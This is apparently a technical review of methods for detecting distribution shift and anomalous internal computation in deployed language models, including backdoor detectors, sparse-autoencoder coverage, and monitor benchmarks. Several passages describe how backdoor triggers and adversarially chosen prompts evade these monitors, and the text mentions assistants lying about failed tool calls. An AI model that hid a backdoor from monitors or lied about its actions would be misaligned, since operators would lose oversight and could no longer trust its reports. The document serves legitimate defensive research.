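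The study also found a significant difference that nobody had planned between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposedly split at random. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set. The difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With one standard network, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.99 with windows of 500 images, but 0.87 with 50 and 0.61 with 10. Their own method did better on small windows, reaching 0.95 with 50 images and 0.78 with 10. It sets ten confidence thresholds, each exceeded by a known share of the reference images, and raises an alarm when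 too few images in the window exceed them. Since it stores only the thresholds and the expected shares, it doesn't have to reprocess the reference set for each window. This method also relies on the monitored model's outputs.

### Windows of language-model prompts

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) used prompts alone to detect model extraction attacks, in which someone sends a service many queries and trains a copy of the model on the replies. Each query may look ordinary, so they embedded windows of 1,500 queries and used MMD to compare them with normal traffic. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the MMD values between batches of normal traffic, so they needed no examples of attacks.

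Across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, the test raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows. A 95th-percentile threshold would ordinarily produce 5% false alarms. The rate was probably lower because each window's score averaged comparisons with 20 reference batches, while the threshold came from single comparisons, which vary more. The test detected 59.0% of windows in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and every window at 25% or more. In five of the pairings, detection at a 5% share fell from 74.4% with windows of 1,500 queries to 1.2% with windows of 100. Detection at a 5% share also ranged from 52% to 72% depending on the embedding model.

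The reference traffic has to be clean. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference pool, detection of windows with 5% attack queries fell by about half, to 31.0%. At 10%, the test flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of those with 10% attack queries, because the attack was now part of the baseline.

In these experiments, the normal queries in each window came from the same pool as the reference, but real traffic is less stable. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured how prompts vary in WildChat, a collection of a million real user queries gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. It compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. The average was 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.61 for prompts from different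 kinds of user, grouped by when they joined and how much they wrote. For prompts from different places, it was only 0.05. Language may partly explain the low score for location, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French even though the study was meant to include only English. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format.

With shifts this large, a sensitive test that compares each window with the evaluation set would raise an alarm almost every time. An operator can compare each window with recent traffic instead, but that test detects whether traffic has changed since last month, not whether it differs from what the evaluation covered. An operator may need both comparisons.

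### Testing again and again

A service runs for months, but a two-sample test at the 5% level keeps the false alarm rate to 5% only if it is run once. If it is run on a fresh window of traffic every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if the traffic never changes. Retesting a growing sample as data arrives also raises the false alarm rate, which reached 20% in simulations for *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025). *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that an operator who keeps sampling until such a test rejects will eventually get a rejection, even without a shift.

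Factories faced the same problem when inspecting goods, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has occurred and never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(zₜ)/f₀(zₜ)])

Here zₜ is the latest observation, f₀ gives its probability before the change, and f₁ gives its probability afterwards. The reset to zero prevents a long normal period from pushing the statistic far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

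Suppose 52% of restaurant reviews mention the ambience before a change and 88% do so after it. A review that mentions ambience adds ln(0.88/0.52), or 0.53, to the total, and a review that doesn't mention it subtracts 1.39. The total falls by an average of 0.39 per review before the change and rises by an average of 0.30 after it. An alarm threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 reviews before a false alarm, and the total takes about 23 reviews to reach it after the change.

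The calculation assumes that the operator knows in advance what will change and by how much. Testing by betting removes that requirement. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each observation, bets on how that observation will differ from normal traffic. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λr, where λ is the size of the bet and r is the return. The returns are set so that no strategy makes money on average if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at that point keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how often the operator checks. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to reject the null hypothesis when wealth passes 1/α, where α is the allowed false alarm rate.

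Being able to check at any time usually makes a test somewhat less powerful. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), a fixed test on 100 observations has a 91% chance of detecting a small change in an average, compared with 79% for the most popular sequential test.

A single bet also works badly when the change comes late, because the program may lose most of its money before then. The remedy is to stake a new unit at every observation and add up the wealth from all these bets:

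Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

If there is no change, total wealth grows on average by no more than the one unit put in at each observation. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 observations. Using the largest of the separate bets instead of their sum gives a version of CUSUM.

This guarantee is weaker than a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the number of false alarms it allows depends on how many prompts the service receives. At a million prompts a day, a threshold of 1,000 could mean a thousand false alarms daily. Limiting them to about one a month requires a threshold of 30 million. In the restaurant example, that increase would lengthen the delay only from about 23 reviews to 58, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

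### Learning what to watch for

The bettor can be any program that uses only past data, so it can learn what kind of change to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind for text and images. At each step, the program estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell observations before that point from those after it. It then bets that the classifier will score the next observation higher than the average for a calibration set, which is a fixed sample of normal data.

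The guarantee is asymptotic because a finite calibration set only approximates normal traffic. As the set grows, the average wait for a false alarm becomes at least 1/α observations. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the classifier never uses the calibration set. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough for target waits of up to 10,000 observations. Nobody has shown that 30 would be enough for a target of 30 million, where small errors in the average have far longer to accumulate.

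The comparison included four adaptive monitors. One used embeddings, and another used sparse autoencoder features of those embeddings, which are not features of the monitored model. The third used yes-or-no questions about the data, which a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) proposed, and the fourth averaged the embedding and question monitors. The fixed monitors tracked either distance from the centre of the calibration data or movement in a direction chosen beforehand. Delay was the average number of observations after the change until an alarm or the end of the stream.

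- Restaurant reviews. The share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The question monitor was fastest and only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. It learned questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The averaged monitor came second.
- Bird photographs. In one set of streams, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The averaged monitor was fastest for both changes, followed by the question monitor.
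- Clinical notes. An AI scribe drafts notes of medical visits, which clinicians then correct. The researchers compared corrections from the 60 days before and after a model update in a rheumatology department. The averaged and embedding monitors were fastest, probably because the update altered the whole structure of the drafts rather than one nameable feature. The questions were still useful for diagnosis, since they showed that clinicians were deleting less unnecessary material.

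One fixed monitor was given a description of the true change but was still slow to detect it in the restaurant reviews. A person who correctly guesses what will change may still fail to express it as a useful direction in embedding space. The question monitor avoids this problem but costs more. The median cost was $2.26 for a stream of up to 350 reviews and $13.59 for a stream of up to 250 clinical notes. A busy chat service could afford to run it only on a sample of traffic.

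Chat also violates the independence assumption. Xie notes that users adapt to earlier replies and that tools and retrieved documents feed back into later prompts. Twenty messages from one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence of a change than 20 messages from separate users. Sampling one prompt per conversation reduces the problem, though events such as a news story can still change many users' prompts at once.

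### Familiar prompts, new processing

The clinical monitor detected a change in the model because its data included the scribe's drafts and the clinicians' corrections. A test on the patients' visits alone could not have detected it if the visits had stayed the same. Xie points out more broadly that drift can arise in the model, its tools or its refusal policy as well as in the prompts.

Even when the prompts contain a difference that would reveal the shift, the encoding may discard it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that one can easily construct a shift that leaves the encoded distribution unchanged. They consider such shifts very unlikely without an adversary and do not offer their methods as a defence against one. A backdoor usually involves an adversary, and a trigger phrase such as "as agreed last spring" may barely change the embedding of a long invoice.

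Attackers can also choose prompts that score as normal on the test. When Liu and colleagues selected attack queries to lower the MMD score in one setting, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%. The selection also reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Evading the test might weaken a backdoor attack much less, because a few words are enough to trigger the backdoor.

A trigger would be easier to find if it became common. If a fifth of all invoices began to include the phrase, a monitor that proposes questions might learn to check for mentions of an earlier agreement and raise an alarm. But it would raise the same alarm if customers had renewed their contracts in spring and the model was checking every invoice properly. The prompts could be identical in both cases, and only how the model gets from the phrase to the approval would differ.

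## Measuring how far activations lie from those seen in evaluation

The simplest way to look for a difference in processing is to record the model's activations on the reference set and measure how far each new activation lies from them. The operator picks a layer and a token, collects the activation there for every reference input, and computes the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. The score for a new activation x is its Mahalanobis distance:

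d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference activations vary little. Suppose an activation had only two entries, one that rises with the size of an invoice and one that rises with how thoroughly the model checks for a purchase order. In the reference set, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the model checks large invoices more thoroughly. Invoice A, at (2, 2), is very large and the model checks it thoroughly. Invoice B, at (1, −1), is fairly large but the model barely checks it.

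A is twice as far from the mean as B by ordinary distance (2.83 versus 1.41), but B is farther by Mahalanobis distance (4.47 versus 2.05). If the reference activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of them lie farther out than A by this second measure, and about 1 in 22,000 lie farther out than B.

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as one oval cloud. If the evaluation contained coding prompts and cooking prompts, the activations may form two clouds, and a point in the empty space between them could lie close to the mean. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest reference activations. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how tightly reference points surround the new activation with how tightly they surround its neighbours, so the same gap counts as more unusual in a crowded region. Both methods require the operator to store the reference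 activations, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only μ and Σ.

### Layer, token and covariance

The layer that best reveals an anomaly varies between models. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used one middle-to-late layer in each of six models, where they expected activations to contain safety-relevant features but not yet to be specialised in predicting the next word. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from a backdoor appears in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. An operator who doesn't know what the anomaly will be can't choose the best layer in advance, so the paper's method scores the change from each layer to the next and combines the scores.

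The choice of token determines which part of the model's work the score reflects. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses the last token of the prompt, so it can block a response before it starts. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the response, so their score also reflects what the model wrote. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages over all tokens, which risks diluting the signal, as Kramár and colleagues found with probes on long prompts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, fits a separate distribution at each token position and takes the largest distance. This worked better than pooling the positions, perhaps because activations differ between positions even on normal inputs.

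The covariance is the hardest part to estimate. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and if there are fewer reference inputs than entries, Σ has no inverse. One remedy is to keep only the variances and ignore how entries vary together, but in the invoice example this would give the same result as ordinary distance, and the monitor would miss B. Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix. A third is to keep only the directions in which the reference activations vary most, but this discards the low-variance directions, where the most informative anomalies appear according to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*.

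### Models that answer by two different rules

Testing whether such scores detect a change of mechanism requires a model with two known ways of answering the same questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

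- Addition. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 44 + 22 = 76 and rejects 66.
- Population. Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, Bob goes by whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- Inference. Asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob goes by whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, an Indian city of two million people counts as having more than 30,000 inhabitants under either rule. This is like a backdoored model approving a valid invoice because of a phrase.

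The researchers also made the normal examples harder in testing than in fitting. They fitted each detector on Alice's questions from the easiest 25% of a set, then tested whether it could separate Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest 25%. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy cases. A useful detector must flag Bob's questions without also flagging Alice's for being harder than the ones used for fitting.

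The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95 across 11 of the sets, and those built on other kinds of probe averaged at least 0.90. To build them, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answer, then calculated the Mahalanobis distance of the list of probe outputs rather than of the raw activations. The method plausibly works because the middle layers of these models still encoded the correct answer when Bob's name was in the prompt, while later layers sometimes followed his rule instead, and Alice's examples would rarely show that mismatch. Detection was nearly perfect on most sets but weaker on three in which the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

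### What happened when the names varied

This design was flawed because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. A text search for "Alice" would have scored a perfect 1.0 without access to the model.

EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment with 16 Alice-like names that called for correct answers and 16 Bob-like names that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like ones, so every name in the test was new to the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that, with Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, varying the names improved detection only on the modular addition set and often made it much worse. The method based on probe outputs also did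 significantly worse, although a probe that tracked only the correct answer should have ignored the name.

So the original success came at least partly from detecting features of the input rather than the mechanism. The same can happen with any activation detector, because activations encode the words of the prompt as well as what the model does with them. A high AUROC on triggered prompts doesn't show which of the two the detector responded to.

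Varying the names reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The model must recognise a name as Bob-like before switching rules, and a detector may respond to that recognition even if the model doesn't then switch. A stricter control would add names that resemble the Bob-like ones but leave the model answering correctly. If the detector flagged those too, it would be responding to the kind of name rather than the change of rules. An input-space test on the same prompts would be another useful comparison.

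### Results with the harder design

The 2025 study used the varied names to test detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC for several of the detectors.

| Quantity and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, using the whole test batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
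| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Count of features never active on the trusted set | not reported | 0.737 |

The batch method, called quantum entropy, uses the test inputs without their labels. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then finds the directions in which the test batch varies more. An input scores high if its activations lie far out along those directions. If many anomalous inputs share one mechanism, their activations shift together, revealing a direction that could not be identified from a single input.

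This advantage may not carry over to deployment. Bob has one faulty rule and accounts for a substantial part of the test batch. Rare anomalies would add almost nothing to the batch's variance, and a harmless new topic could easily determine the main direction of variance instead. Access to the batch also did not guarantee an advantage, since two other methods that used it averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, no better than the best single-input scores. The study compares the batch setting to one in which an operator collects past anomalies and gradually improves the detector. Catching an anomaly the first time it occurs requires a score that works on single inputs.

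Results also varied widely around these averages, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, the best detector had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the five arithmetic sets, but the best detectors on the other five sets ranged from 0.558 to 0.741. In three of those five, Llama had not properly learned to switch rules, so there was little to detect. It had learned to switch in the other two, which covered population and judging whether a review is positive, but the best detectors still reached only 0.581 and 0.741.

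A harmless difference between the trusted and test examples can spoil the comparison. In one set of science questions, the answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. Alice's test examples therefore differed from the trusted set for a reason unrelated to how she answered. Even with Mistral, the best AUROC on this set was 0.642.

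EleutherAI found that detection depended closely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of name, relative to the overall variance. No detector did well when the squared distance was below 1% of that variance. Llama separated the two kinds of name less than Mistral did, even though it was more accurate and still clearly followed Bob's rule on several sets. With only two models, this comparison can't show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve. EleutherAI called the results "discouraging", gave the work lower priority, and concluded that a model could develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

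### Scoring effects instead of activations

Attribution scores were meant to capture more directly how the model produces its answer. They use gradients to estimate, for each attention head, how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head produced its average output. The detector applies Mahalanobis distance or LOF to these estimated effects. An activation may contain Bob's name even when the name doesn't affect the answer, but an attribution score should give weight only to information that does.

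Attributions did not consistently beat plain activations. On Mistral the averages were almost the same, and on Llama attributions did worse. The exception was the inference set with Mistral, where Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.568 on activations and 0.908 on attributions when EleutherAI combined the scores from all layers. The two kinds of score seem to carry partly different information, since their results across sets and layers had a correlation of only 0.60, but combining them didn't improve the average.

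The attributions may have measured the wrong components. EleutherAI also compared prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and traced which connections switched the answer. On several sets, one connection between the last two MLP blocks appeared to play a large role, but scores calculated from attention heads could not show this. This tracing requires known examples of the anomaly, so it can explain why a detector failed but can't serve as a detector.

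Changing how the activations are represented made even less difference. Across sets and layers, the count of previously unseen sparse autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with Mahalanobis distance, and LOF's correlation with it was 0.97. In EleutherAI's earlier analysis, keeping only the main directions of variance lowered the average for Mistral from 0.871 to 0.796, though it helped on the inference set. The choice of layers mattered far more. On the population set, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.635 over single layers and reached 1.0 when EleutherAI combined the layers.

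### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the weaknesses of such detectors come from their basic design. They criticize using a classifier's features, its activations just before the final layer, to detect inputs from a new distribution. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those seen in training, but the operator wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The score can miss an input from a new distribution if its features resemble those seen in training, and it can flag an unusual input from the training distribution.

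In the first, the features don't distinguish the new inputs from the old, so no choice of distance can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both old and new images in a larger collection. Even that classifier could not fully separate the hardest cases.

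In the second case, the features contain the difference, but irrelevant variation in the distance hides it. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If a new computation shifted the activation by ten standard deviations in one direction only, a probe for that direction would separate shifted from ordinary activations almost perfectly. But the shift would add only 100 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78 and detects about 30% of shifted activations at a false alarm rate of 5%.

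Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the new images themselves to choose how many directions the detector kept. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one kind of new image made detection worse for others, so an operator can't select them in advance. Describing normal data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced an estimated covariance with progressively cruder versions, ending with ordinary distance, detection of new images improved steadily. In the invoice example, by contrast, the covariance exposed B. Which distance works better depends on the direction of the anomaly, which the operator doesn't know.

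The first failure is less damaging for a monitor meant to detect new computation than for one meant to detect new inputs. If a network processes a dog exactly as it processes a cat, the computation is familiar and a low score is correct, even though the network's answer is wrong. No measure of new computation would detect this harmful shift. The second failure is no less damaging for a monitor of new computation, because a backdoor may change only a few directions out of thousands.

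### Replies to the argument

The activations of large models may distinguish more kinds of input, because these models are trained on much broader data than a classifier of cats and trucks. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but found that the improvement is slow. With the largest image model they tested, even the linear classifier trained on the new images had an error of over 5% on the hardest comparison.

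The stronger reply is that a distance score can be useful if it catches failures another monitor misses, even if it is an imperfect measure of what we want to know. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this with guard models, which are separate models trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery and lies about failed tool calls. They tested the monitors on these seven kinds and on an eighth set of unsafe conversations like those in the training data. With 1% of familiar safe conversations raising an alarm, a guard model alone caught an average of 38.8% across the eight sets. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. On the seven new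 kinds alone, it raised the average from about 31% to about 38%. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger working alone.

But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. An operator can therefore correct some false alarms with a few examples, but first has to check that each new kind of traffic is safe, to keep triggered prompts out of the reference data.

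The gain was also small for the failures that were hardest to detect. The combined monitor caught 2.7% of cases in which the assistant lied about missing or failed tools and 1.8% of cases in which it wrote insecure code. The experiment supports using distance scores as a second check on conversations. But the activations came from the guard model, not the model that wrote the responses, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitored model's own activations improve detection.

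Chen and colleagues fitted detectors to the monitored models' own activations, using about 206,000 safe examples for each model, and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.84 to 0.91 on five larger ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 26% and 64% of the harmful cases, depending on the model. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every model. The comparison included only methods that use activations, so it doesn't show whether a test on the text would have done as well. Such a test might have, because harmful requests often differ from ordinary ones in topic.

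Harmless new text also weakened detection here. Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar but safe kinds of text to the normal test inputs and scored everything with their own method, which measures distance between sparse autoencoder features. In three of the six models the AUROC fell below 0.5, so harmful inputs usually scored as less anomalous than safe ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new safe data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 in every model. This adjustment needs few labels, but some must be examples of the harm, and anomaly detection is attractive mainly because it doesn't require such examples.

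Another approach removes ordinary input differences before measuring distance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on harmless prompts, then gives both models a new prompt and measures the gap between their activations. Because both models receive the same prompt, a change of topic should have little effect on the gap, while a hidden behaviour that the second model never learned to reproduce should widen it. The training takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run and needs no examples of inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. A harmless task missing from the training prompts could also produce a gap, so the choice of these prompts matters as much as the choice of reference set does for an ordinary distance measure.

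An attacker can also make activations look normal while the model behaves abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* notes that every detector based on activations shares this weakness.

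## Finding concepts that the evaluation never activated

A distance score can show that an activation is unusual without showing what is unusual about it. An operator could instead record everything inside the model that the evaluation activated and look for deployment traffic that activates something else. Similarly, software testers have long measured coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing, because tests can't reveal a bug in a statement that never runs.

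Every neuron in a network computes a number for every input, so testers have to decide when a neuron counts as covered. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, counted a neuron if at least one test input pushed its output above a threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, used a finer measure. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divided that range into k equal sections, and calculated

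coverage = (number of sections that at least one test input reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and we divide that range into k = 5 equal sections. Test inputs that produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 9 reach three of the five sections, so coverage is 60%. An output of 12 lies outside the range, in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region. They found that standard test sets rarely reached these regions and that adversarial examples raised coverage. They took this as a sign that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to find defects.

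But adversarial examples are new inputs as well as ones that cause errors, and the newness alone could raise coverage. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the two effects in language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They altered characters or words in 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, making one set of changes that left the model's answer the same and another that made it wrong. In models of Llama's type, the harmless changes raised coverage of the corner-case regions by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. Across all the measures and types of model, the harmful changes raised coverage only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. A monitor that counts out-of-range neurons would therefore respond to a harmless misspelling about as strongly as to one that causes an error.

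Threshold measures had the opposite problem. At the lowest threshold, the original texts already covered every neuron in BERT and 96.6% of those in Llama 2, so a monitor would have almost nothing to flag.

Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. Ren and colleagues compared a set of different texts with sets made from slight variations on a few of them, and coverage ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks. It also ranked sets by how well they balanced the categories in 30 of 33 cases. The first comparison follows the evaluation of an earlier measure called Neural Coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute the reasoning behind that evaluation in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, arguing that coverage and diversity are different, so a ranking by diversity can't serve as the correct answer for a coverage measure.

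Kim and colleagues also set out three properties that any coverage measure should have. Adding tests should never lower it, the order of the tests should not matter, and it should have a known maximum, so that testers know when to stop. Neural Coverage lacks all three because it relies on how much neuron outputs vary. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The paper that introduced Neural Coverage suggests ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on which tests come first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%.

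Simply counting what has and hasn't been active meets all three requirements. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an evaluation can activate the neuron and still miss most of what it does. Counting which features of a sparse autoencoder have been active is an attempt to fix this.

### Coverage of concepts

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, measured how strongly benchmarks activate each concept in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For each benchmark item, they averaged a concept's activation over all tokens, so that long items would not count for more than short ones. They then added up these averages over the benchmark and calculated

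coverage of a concept = (its total activation) / (the average total activation of all concepts)

If a dictionary had three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average would be 3, and dividing each total by that average would give coverage of 2, 1 and 0. A concept's score for a set of benchmarks is its average coverage across them, with a zero for any benchmark that never activates it.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts from one of its later layers. The ten benchmarks tested factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. Most concepts had low coverage and a few had very high coverage, including one for the start of a new conversation and one for discussions of English Premier League football. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. Some of these gaps were harmless, since a mathematics test does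 not need to cover football, but others fell within a benchmark's own subject. For example, Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, missed a concept labelled as instructions about how someone should behave.

Together, the ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts, or about 1%. These included the assistant explaining its limitations, the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance. The concepts with the lowest coverage included the need to maintain professional boundaries when asked to role-play, and references to the user's messages. Many of the gaps concerned the assistant's own instructions and role, which matter a great deal in deployment but rarely come up in exam questions. The formula averages over the tokens of the benchmark's input, so a concept that activates only while the model writes its reply could look missing.

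The model also scored lowest on items that activated some concepts in this area, such as politely rejecting an inappropriate request. Bohacek and colleagues caution that a low score may only mean that the concept is active on difficult items.

The coverage scores were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the items. They also analysed the same benchmarks with the activations and dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, and it means a developer can use the method on a model that has no dictionary of its own. But if using another model's concepts gives much the same gaps, those gaps may come from the texts rather than from how Llama processes them, and a developer might have found them by examining only the inputs.

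The method also can't identify a concept as a gap if the model doesn't represent it or the dictionary has no feature for it. An evaluation could therefore activate every feature in the dictionary and still leave out such concepts.

### How many new features to expect

Coverage scores describe the evaluation. No evaluation activates every feature, so an operator monitoring deployment also needs to know how many new features would appear even if nothing had changed.

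The operator can use the evaluation record to estimate how many unseen features a new prompt will activate. Suppose the record shows which features were active on each of 50,000 evaluation prompts, and 400 features were active on exactly one prompt. If one prompt were removed from the record and treated as new, it would add only the features that were active on that prompt alone. Repeating this for every prompt gives 400 new features in 50,000 trials, so a new prompt from the same source should activate about 400/50,000 = 0.008 unseen features on average. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to judge how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't yet seen.

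In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active on a random prompt. After n prompts, the expected number of unseen features on the next one is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and the expected number of features seen exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

For 50,000 prompts the two are practically equal.

A window of 1,000 deployment prompts should therefore show about 8 new features. If new features appear independently, an alarm set at 14 or more would go off in 3.4% of windows where nothing has shifted. A count of 40 would almost never happen by chance, so it would be strong evidence of a shift. These figures depend on several assumptions.

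- The evaluation and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same source, which messages from one conversation are not.
- The recording conditions match. The model, dictionary, layer and threshold for calling a feature active have to stay the same, and so do the format and length of the prompts. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has many more chances to activate a rare feature than one of 200.
- New features appear independently. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because a single prompt in a language missing from the evaluation could activate many new features at once.

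Clustering makes false alarms much more common. If new features always arrived in groups of eight, the expected count would still be 8, but two unusual prompts would be enough to raise an alarm. The false alarm rate would rise from 3.4% to 26%, and a count of 40 or more would occur about once in 270 normal windows. An operator can reduce false alarms by counting the prompts that contain any new feature instead of the features themselves. Setting the threshold by experiment is safer still. The operator repeatedly holds out 1,000 evaluation prompts, compares them with the other 49,000, and measures how much the count varies. Each conversation has to stay entirely within one of the two groups.

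With a sound threshold, the test could detect fairly small shifts. If 1% of the prompts in the window were of a new kind and each activated four new features, the count would rise by 40. The operator could then read the labels of those features and the prompts that activated them, which is a more useful starting point than knowing only that a distance is large.

To catch a rare trigger, the operator could flag every prompt that activates a new feature. At most 0.8% of ordinary prompts would set off false alarms, but on a service with a million prompts a day, that could still be up to 8,000 a day. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, there would be 100 triggered prompts a day, and the operator would catch them all only if the trigger always activated a new feature, which it may not. In EleutherAI's experiments with models that answer by two rules, counting features never active on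 the trusted set did no better than Mahalanobis distance.

### The energy score

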